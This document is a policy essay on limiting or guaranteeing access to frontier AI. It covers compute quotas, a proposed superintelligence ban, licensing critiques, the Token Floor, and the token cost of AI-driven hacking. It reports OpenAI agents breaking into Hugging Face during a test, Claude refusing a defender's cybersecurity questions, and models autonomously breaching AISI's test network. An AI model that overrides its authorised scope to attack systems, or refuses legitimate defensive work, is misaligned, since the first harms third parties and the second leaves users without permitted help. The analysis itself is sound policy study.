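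Fifty thousand H100s provide about 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a whole country's basic quota was half of what Aguirre would allow a single running AI system. The quota also did not vary with population, so India would have had one chip for every 28,000 people and Switzerland one for every 180. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier and the other 17 were in the middle one, even though they share a single market.

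Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status".

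The quotas never took effect, so nobody learned whether they would have worked. But the episode weakens the claim that officials can avoid contentious judgements by using a number. Commerce had to decide which countries to trust before it could apply the same figure to every middle-tier country, and that decision was one of the next administration's reasons for dropping the rule.

### A ban by ability

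In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, tried to limit the supply of compute. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop new building until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is based instead on what an AI system can do.

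The argument for banning an ability instead of capping computing power is that people are afraid of what AI systems can do. A cap would allow a superintelligent system if somebody found an efficient enough way to train it, and would forbid a harmless one that used too much computing power. The bill would ban superintelligence no matter how efficiently it was trained.

Artificial superintelligence is hard to define. The sponsors' press release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, describes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. A model that is as good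 as people at many things and worse at many others could fit the summary's definition but not the press release's. Some of today's models may already fit the summary's definition.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". As Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. The bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes, but it might prohibit some. The ban could cover Fable 5.2, which is already on sale, depending on how officials took Anthropic's biology safeguards into account.

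Sanders and Casar's bill also uses a compute threshold. It would immediately pause work on advanced AI systems, which it defines as those trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. That threshold is low enough for the pause to affect many models that are far from superintelligence. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

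An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorisation to operate. The department could also order a dangerous system to be modified, disconnected from the internet or shut down.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger of superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

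The bill was still in committee in November. Its sponsors had asked Democrats to make it a priority if they won Congress in the midterm elections, and the Democrats won. It would also need President Trump's signature. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

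### The case against slowing down

Trump sees AI as a race and told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If so, it can slow down for a while without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. The group adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign spies. If those companies raced ahead, China might get the results almost immediately.

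These are rough estimates, and MIRI's is only about six months. Even the longer estimate would justify a pause of months, not years. The AI Futures Project accepts this and would let American companies speed up again if China was about to take the lead. A permanent cap or a ban would need China's agreement, which Sanders and Casar want the government to seek.

Amodei wants to slow AI development but objects to stopping it. He wrote on November 30 that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He also wants the law to reward safer developers, which a flat cap would not do.

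The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes faster scientific and technological progress, warns in an August 2026 report that a decision to slow AI "should not be taken lightly", since better models could bring economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. It finds good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but is less sure how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous the result would be.

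It does allow for slowing down, however. It proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute into serving customers, developing new applications or making AI safer. AI progress might still be much faster than it is today.

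The Institute for Progress's plan is close to the AI Futures Project's, since both would move chips from the developers' own research to the public. They differ mainly over when to act. The AI Futures Project wants to begin trials now with a small share of compute for safety. The Institute for Progress wants for now to measure the danger, improve the government's expertise and develop ways to verify what companies do, all of which would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small.

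The report's approach avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but the thresholds have to be ready in time. The report calls for "rigorous analysis" to set them, and it includes the question of how long policymakers have if progress stays exponential. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR puts AI's share of that research above 99% by 2032. A crude cap on computing power could be in force well before either date.

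The Institute for Progress also fears that if a serious accident happened before officials had a plan, the public would demand action and politicians might hastily choose something like a ban on new data centres. Such a ban would slow research, but it would also leave less computing capacity for customers.

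## The view that access should stay open, or be guaranteed

Some critics object even to a limit that experts have prepared carefully, because somebody still has to set it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Capable AI gives power to people who can use it freely. It can help a company build better products, a tenant fight an eviction or an army break into an enemy's computers.
2. Whoever sets a quota, or decides who may use a model, decides who gets that power.
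3. Only a few people are in a position to make these decisions, and they have interests of their own. Executives need revenue, and officials have allies and opponents.
4. Limits on AI will therefore tend to move power towards those few people and whoever they favour.

This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Managers who sincerely believe that their own staff are the safest users of a dangerous model will restrict it to those staff. In 2026 a handful of people did decide who got access. Lutnick attached a list of permitted organisations to a letter, and Anthropic picked the first partners in Glasswing. It is harder to show that limits make power more concentrated, since rich customers already get the most out of AI without any legal limit.

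### Howard on partial access

Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches programmers to build AI models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. "Dislightenment" is his name for a reversal of the Enlightenment, the period when, in his account, societies began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote.

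Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to stop people from having the model itself and leave them only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff still have the whole model and can retrain it, study its parameters and use it without the safeguards.

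Howard expects this gap to grow, partly because developers will use their best models to build better ones. He also expects people who want power to try to get the full model by theft, bribery or blackmail, or by rising through the company that owns it or the government department that oversees it. He thinks a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world, because it would have the final say over who could build the technology.

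He then considers two futures. If AI stops improving at some moderately useful level, licensing will have been unnecessary but not very harmful. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing will do the most damage, because being shut out will harm people most. So the assumption that makes licensing seem urgent also strengthens the case against it. But someone could agree that a licensing board would have frightening power and still consider it less dangerous than a model that helps anyone start a pandemic.

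Howard would regulate uses of AI instead. People who connect AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need a safety audit first. Governments would secure the chemical laboratories and DNA printers that an attacker would need. Open-source models would let many more experts look for threats and work on defences.

The Hugging Face incident in July is evidence for this view. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's Claude models to analyse the attack because their safeguards blocked broad questions about cybersecurity. It used GLM, a Chinese open-source model, instead. Trusted access is meant for defenders like Hugging Face, but a company that has just discovered a break-in may not have time to apply.

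The same incident also counts against Howard's argument that a model does nothing until somebody uses it, so developing one cannot be harmful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Running a test is a kind of use, but rules about customers' applications would not have covered it.

Howard also thought there was plenty of time. He cited an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1%. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now expect to automate AI research by 2028, so his advice to wait and learn looks much weaker than it did in 2023. If anything, though, fast progress makes his warning about concentrated power more pressing.

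### Narayanan and Kapoor on nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also oppose licensing, but they doubt that AI will become an uncontrollable superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a technology like electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They worry more about people using it for their own ends, from terrorism to ordinary profit-seeking that widens inequality.

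They use the word "nonproliferation", borrowed from nuclear policy, for any attempt to limit how many people or organisations have powerful AI. Their examples are export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models. They doubt that governments could enforce such limits for long. But they also think that limits would do harm even while they worked:

- With fewer competitors, more of the economy would rely on the same few models, and one flaw could expose everyone. They compare this to the 2000s, when a worm written for Microsoft Windows could spread through most of the world's computers.
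- Governments that counted on keeping AI scarce would neglect other defences and be unprepared if someone stole a model's parameters.
- Only the leading companies' researchers would have the deep access that some safety research requires.

They also object on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think estimates of AI risk are such beliefs. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe can do neither, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

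That standard is hard to meet because nobody can have a statistical record of a catastrophe that would happen only once. A government that followed the principle strictly would have to wait for smaller accidents before acting. Some have now happened, and they give officials better grounds than forecasts alone.

Releasing open models and encouraging competition would help if AI is a normal technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their approach could make a superintelligence harder to control. They see no compromise that avoids this problem. They therefore recommend starting with measures that help in either case, such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting accidents and giving defenders better tools. For now, they would also cautiously promote open models and be ready to change course.

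They returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written when the June executive order was still a rumour. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more extraordinary an intervention is, they argue, the stronger its justification should be.

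In Lutnick's June 12 letter, Commerce acted on what attackers might do with Fable 5. The order cut off ordinary customers, and the bureau's head said that no interagency review had taken place. Warner's bill would also apply before any harm occurred, but it would have to pass Congress, and developers would still decide whether to release their models.

Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of limits to say where they would stop. Keeping a capability scarce could require restrictions on open-weight models, then on APIs, then perhaps on where researchers may travel. They note that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to describe bomb-making on the internet, but the eventual law covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. They also note that the US government tried to restrict encryption software and investigated a programmer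 for releasing it, but later relented, and encryption now makes online banking possible. They acknowledge that the public has sometimes accepted new government powers, as it did when terrorists began to use dynamite.

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, think-tank analyst Loesel (2026) describes how a registration requirement in China became a licensing system. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the requirement to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied that a model fitted "core socialist values". Loesel expects American officials to ask for more over time too, because a company that cannot earn money until they approve its model will agree to a lot.

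American companies can take their government to court, which weakens the comparison. But in June Anthropic negotiated instead, and its promises included setting aside computing power for government research. Loesel would keep the voluntary tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which give officials information but no veto.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose building resilience instead, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and hospitals, schools and power grids to get AI-assisted security testing. They admit that governments have done little of this so far. Until governments do more, open access will give attackers better tools to use against hospitals that have had no help with their defenses.

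In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks governments will take control of frontier AI whatever the critics say, because the risks to national security are real. Leicht asks instead for security measures that distribute some of the power, so that spy agencies or "capricious political appointees" do not end up controlling frontier AI.

### The charge that pacing would create a cartel

Howard argued that licensing would protect established companies by making newcomers ask for permission. Newcomers would also have to pay for compliance, and much of the cost is the same for a company of any size. If testing, risk reports and outside evaluators cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 million in revenue would spend half of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.1%.

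A limit on supply also tends to keep prices up. Customers already want more tokens than providers can serve, so a legal cap on sales would let providers charge more for each token. Pacing limits new models rather than tokens, but it could also help companies that already have good models, because those models would take longer to become outdated and the companies could spend less on training replacements.

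David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has made this accusation for over a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. In August 2026 Sacks called the idea of a self-regulatory body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He thought it would delay models for years while China won. Current American proposals would delay them by weeks or months.

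The American Conservative took the charge further in October. It argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI struggle to make a profit because they spend so much keeping up with one another, and that if all of them slowed down together, each could spend less without being overtaken. The magazine pointed out that Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" from competition law so that companies can discuss safety. It compared this with railway companies lobbying for laws that made them publish their rates, which let them catch any cartel member that secretly undercut the others. Outside evaluators, it argued, would similarly let AI companies check that their rivals had slowed down.

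The comparison is fair as far as incentives go. Any agreement to slow down needs a way to catch cheats, whatever its purpose. A waiver for safety discussions would not allow companies to fix prices, but a joint slowdown could raise their profits even if nobody mentioned prices. This doesn't show that profit is the motive, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also slowed down alone when doing so helped their rivals.

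### Who pays the evaluators

The American Conservative adds that Amodei's preferred evaluators have ties to Anthropic. It says that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, partly funds METR. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by their frontier AI staff. It does not name Open Philanthropy among its funders, but the list ends with "many others", so it neither confirms nor rules out the claim. METR's rules seem to have become stricter. In an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, its founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if such gifts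 made up less than half of its funding.

Critics have better evidence of social ties than of financial ones. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which would be a problem regardless of social ties.

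The magazine's other claim, that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator, misreads the announcement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for this work. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* describes the same arrangement. Neither mentions a $1 billion fee.

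But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, while METR would use its own money. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group, and Anthropic expected about 30,000 Accenture staff to receive training on its models.

On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers wrote in a public letter that independent evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture appears to fail that test, so the magazine had good reason to doubt its independence, even though it was wrong about the payment. Anthropic accepts that in the long term the money should come from governments or a shared pool.

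### Do thresholds protect small companies?

Supporters of regulation answer that small companies would not have to comply. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Anthropic's June framework partly does this through its $500 million revenue threshold.

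In the earlier example, the company with $20 million in revenue would now pay nothing. A company that had just reached $500 million would spend 2% of its revenue on the same $10 million of compliance. That cost would be annoying, but hardly enough to strangle a start-up "in the cradle", as The American Conservative warns.

The magazine answers that a plan can exempt small firms and still create a cartel. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, and his plan covered only companies with at least 50 employees. A threshold spares small firms the cost of complying, but it doesn't stop large companies from agreeing to compete less.

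### A market that is already concentrated

All these arguments assume that, without limits, people would have fairly open access. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Yale Law & Policy Review, disputes this, arguing that an oligopoly already controls much of AI even without licensing. Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for AI graphics chips, depending on the estimate. Three companies dominated cloud computing, and one Dutch firm, ASML, made the equipment needed for the smallest chips.

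The market for models is also concentrated. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech that closed models get about 80% of use and 96% of revenue. Customers who build their products around a provider's API depend on that provider's decisions. When OpenAI changed the way software connected to GPT-3.5, developers faced costly changes to hundreds of applications.

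According to the Yale article, open-weight models help less than Howard hoped because anyone who runs one at scale still needs chips and usually a cloud company. The article suggests rules that US law has long applied to railways and telephone networks, such as a duty to serve all customers on equal terms. Such a duty would limit the companies' power to choose their customers, as opponents of metering want. Without an exception for safety, it would also have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos Preview to everyone.

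### The right to compute

Some American states have tried to protect access by restraining the government. Montana was the first to pass such a law, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on April 16, 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The law's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had earlier passed a law to protect people who use computers to mine Bitcoin.

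The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases a right to compute on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. Any government restriction on people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American judges call this strict scrutiny, the hardest test they apply to a law. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, machine learning and online services.

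The Act lists four examples of a compelling interest:

- making critical infrastructure controlled by AI adopt a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from someone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes;
- preventing nuisances, such as noise, from data centres.

The list is open-ended, so Montana could argue that preventing a biological attack is also a compelling interest, and few judges would disagree. The state would then have to show that nothing less restrictive would work, which would be much harder for a general token quota than for a filter on questions about pathogens.

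The Act would not have helped a Montanan who lost access to Fable 5 in June. It binds only state and local government and expressly does not override federal law, so it does not affect the Commerce Department's powers or a provider's own rate limits. It is most useful to someone who wants to run an open-weight model on their own computer and fears that Montana might forbid it.

Other states have moved slowly. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC Action urged New Hampshire to become the second state with such a law, warning that state legislatures had considered over 2,000 bills on AI and related technologies. But the bill went to further study instead of becoming law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*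 (2025), which lists no later vote.

### A Token Floor

Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, wants the government to guarantee everyone a minimum level of access, because a right to compute is of little use to someone who cannot afford it. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026), he warns of a society in which justice and opportunity go to whoever has the largest AI budget.

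Frazier imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer drafts an eviction notice with AI and her insurer uses AI to reject a claim, while she has only a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. He cites a finding by Julian Nyarko of Stanford that law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over those of other professors 75% of the time. If AI is that good, giving Maria access to it could matter as much as giving her a lawyer.

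Under his Token Floor, Congress would create an AI Access Fund and the Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases from certified providers. Each American would get a monthly allowance of tokens to spend on any certified model. The money would come from a charge on the revenue of large frontier AI companies, or from the Universal Service Fund, which collects money from telephone companies to subsidise phone and broadband service.

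Frazier doesn't give the size of the allowance or a price, so any estimate of the cost has to assume both. Take a million tokens a month, or about 750,000 words, at an average of $10 per million. That is a little above the $8 that Anthropic charges for input to Fable 5.2, since output usually costs more. For 340 million Americans:

340 million people × 12 million tokens a year × $10 per million tokens = $40.8 billion a year

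The Universal Service Fund spends roughly $8 billion a year, so its entire budget would cover only about a fifth of the plan's cost. It would also be an odd source, because people without broadband could not use the tokens. A 5% charge on AI companies' revenue would cover the cost only if that revenue reached $816 billion. Using a smaller model at $1 per million tokens would cut the cost to about $4 billion, and bulk discounts and unused allowances would lower it further.

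The government would need chips as well as money. If the model had 100 billion active parameters and the chips ran at 10% of their peak speed, serving the full allowance would take about 265,000 H100s running day and night, and more at the busiest hours. While chips are scarce, guaranteeing that capacity would mean longer waits or higher prices for other customers.

A million tokens would be plenty for Maria's letters to her landlord but would not put her on equal terms with a large company. An investor writing in Asia Times estimated in April that a serious setup for programming with AI agents costs $4,000 a month per developer, which at $10 per million tokens would buy 400 times her allowance. The same article says that text in non-Latin scripts takes two to six times as many tokens, so someone writing in Arabic would get much less from the allowance than someone writing in English.

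Frazier prefers his plan to two proposals from technology companies. Sam Altman has suggested "Universal Basic Compute", which would give every citizen a monthly share of a future model, GPT-7. Frazier thinks this would leave one company with too much control. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has proposed distributing access through a "dynamic auction system", but people with little money can be outbid.

The Token Floor would not address most of Howard's complaint. It guarantees people an amount of use, but the provider would still hold the parameters and keep its safeguards on the models. A country could adopt it and still license frontier models.

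### Tokens for the people who check the companies

Frazier also worries about researchers and regulators. At a September panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), he said that only people with tokens and chips can do the research needed to hold AI companies to account. His example was METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers worked unpaid, did not see all the relevant files and used $400,000 in API credits from OpenAI, the company they were investigating.

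At $10 per million, those credits would buy 40 billion tokens, about 3,300 years of a citizen's allowance, so evaluators would need a separate, much larger public grant. METR also uses free tokens from AI companies in its other work, and Barnes has listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. Paying for those tokens with public money would remove one way for a company to pressure its evaluators. Getting them the missing files would still require a legal duty to provide access, like the one in Amodei's plan.

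Another panellist, Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School, called for a tax on tokens. The tax could pay for the research grants, but it would make AI more expensive for people like Maria once they had used up their allowance.

### Subsidy and certification

A Token Floor would give AI companies a large, dependable source of revenue. If people spent their allowances in the same proportions as today's revenue, companies with closed models would receive 96% of the money, or about $39 billion of the $40.8 billion. Frazier responds that people could switch between certified providers as easily as they change banks. That would make providers compete for the money, but most of it would still go to the few companies with the best models. If the government raised the money by taxing those companies, much of it would go back to them.

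The Yale article suggests public options, which would avoid part of this problem. A public agency could run an open-weight model and let everyone use it. No model developer would then receive a subsidy, though the agency would probably still buy its chips from Nvidia. But many people would hesitate to discuss a tax dispute or an immigration case with a chatbot run by the government.

Certification gives the state power even if private companies run the models. Someone has to decide which providers qualify, and a company that loses certification could lose millions of customers. Loesel's warning about approval applies here too. An official might start by requiring safeguards against cyberattacks and later require particular answers about federal policy. The Pentagon's ban on Mythos shows that a dispute over terms can determine what the government buys.

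The power would still be weaker than a licensing authority's, because anyone could keep paying for an uncertified model. Congress could weaken it further by writing the criteria into law and letting rejected providers appeal to a court. Congress could also drop certification and let people spend the allowance on any lawful model, but public money would then pay for models with no safeguards.

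## Whether a token quota can stop misuse without stopping ordinary use

Unlike a Token Floor, a quota meant to prevent misuse would set a maximum, and it could work only if harmful jobs took clearly more tokens than legitimate ones. Let L be the most tokens a legitimate user needs in a day, and D the fewest that are enough to do serious harm. A daily quota Q then has to satisfy:

L ≤ Q < D

If a harmful task takes fewer tokens than the heaviest legitimate use, any quota low enough to stop the harm also stops some legitimate work. A quota that blocked only a few legitimate customers could still be workable, because officials might accept their frustration or exempt them. But a quota low enough to stop hacking, the danger behind most of the restrictions of 2026, would block far too much legitimate work.

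### The price of a break-in

The best published measurement of D for hacking comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI and the American security firm SpecterOps built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a route through the network. A model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and has to obtain a scrambled form of the research administrator's password.

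Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the test network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. It cost $168 at OpenAI's public prices, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The fastest run cost about $50.

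Several things made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from the start. A real company might therefore cost more to break into, or the models might fail to break in at all. AISI nevertheless describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, and better tools or a human guide could lower the cost.

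Current rate limits would hardly have interfered with these runs. The median run averaged about 79,000 tokens a minute, and in October OpenAI allowed even its lowest tier 1 million tokens a minute on GPT-6 Astra.

### The price of a day's work

OpenAI has published what its own researchers use. Priced at the rates customers pay, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Set against the median attack:

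$2,400 ÷ $168 ≈ 14

A daily spending limit just low enough to block that attack would give the median researcher about a fourteenth of their usual allowance, or 34 minutes of an eight-hour day. Blocking the fastest run would leave the researcher ten minutes. Even if the attack cost ten times AISI's figure, it would still cost less than the researcher's usual day of use.

OpenAI's researchers are unusually heavy users, and their employer makes the product. The investor's estimate of $4,000 a month for a developer working with AI agents is probably closer to ordinary professional use. Over 21 working days, that is $190 a day, slightly more than the cost of one attack. People who only chat with a model use far less. The million tokens a month assumed earlier for Frazier's Token Floor is about a seventy-third of what the median attack uses, so a cap of a few million tokens a day would rarely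 affect anyone who used AI that lightly. A quota can separate people who chat from people who leave agents running for hours, but the second group includes both programmers and attackers.

Ordinary use also grows too fast for a fixed quota. OpenAI put its median researcher's use at just over $600 a day in mid-August, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives $1,500 for September. If a regulator had set the cap at twice the August median, it would have blocked half of the median researcher's use by October.

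Defensive security work is the legitimate use that most resembles an attack. Intruders and defenders both have to search for a way in, so a quota low enough to stop intruders would stop defenders too. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's engineers pointed several models at a test copy of their own research platform. Using less than £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data, which the engineers thought routine review would probably have missed. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* puts the cost at $152 per fix.

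### Lower odds and slower attacks

A quota might make attacks less likely to succeed even if it cannot prevent them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which the success rate at hacking rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, halving a quota from 50 million to 25 million tokens would cut an attacker's chance of success from 30% to about 25%, and everyone who had been using the full quota would lose half of it.

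Much deeper cuts do have a large effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. With 50 million tokens per task, the best models could complete tasks of about 14 hours, but with 2.5 million, only about two hours. The Last Ones, an easier simulated network than Zero Energy, requires a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete it, in three of ten attempts, and was still making progress as it neared the limit of 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A quota of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped all of those attempts if attackers could not get round it.

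This is the best evidence for quotas, but the same research also undermines it. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software engineering tasks. In both groups, tasks that would take a person longer needed more tokens. Roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work millions, and a week's work billions. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, but it means a token quota mostly limits how long a job can be, whether that job is an attack or legitimate software.

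Other kinds of work would suffer unevenly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured success against token budgets on seven sets of tasks:

- In hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.
- On everyday command-line tasks, all six models tested were still improving at 10 million.
- In advanced mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average.
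- On difficult medical questions, going beyond 16,000 tokens added almost nothing.

So a strict quota would barely affect someone asking about their symptoms but would hinder a mathematician considerably. The medical result also suggests why quotas are a poor defence against biological weapons. If answers to dangerous biology questions need as few tokens as answers to medical ones, they would fit within any quota that left the model usable. Some hacking tasks are short too. GPT-5.5 solved one difficult challenge in about ten minutes for $1.73, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

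A quota could also slow an attack. At 5 million tokens a day, the median Zero Energy attack would take 15 days instead of 15 hours. The delay would give a company more time to shut the attacker out, but only if it noticed the intrusion. When AISI's engineers attacked their own platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing, while a more advanced one picked up some of the aggressive behaviour.

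### Harms that depend on volume

Quotas look more promising against misuse that requires doing the same thing many times. Breaking into one company might take 73 million tokens, but attacking a thousand similar ones would take 73 billion and cost $168,000. Similarly, a fraudster who sent a personalised 500-token message to each of 10 million people would use 5 billion tokens, far more than any honest individual would use for correspondence. But a bank or an airline might well write to that many customers, so the quota would need a higher limit for established businesses.

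Distillation also depends on volume, because the copier needs many answers to train on. Leicht writes in *Cut Off* that developers six to nine months behind the frontier owe part of their success to distillation, and that it requires "more or less unfettered access to API tokens". A quota therefore ought to be a good defence. Leicht expects the frontier companies to respond with stricter identity checks and more restrictive default access, and notes that many of their employees think usage policies and monitoring could solve the problem.

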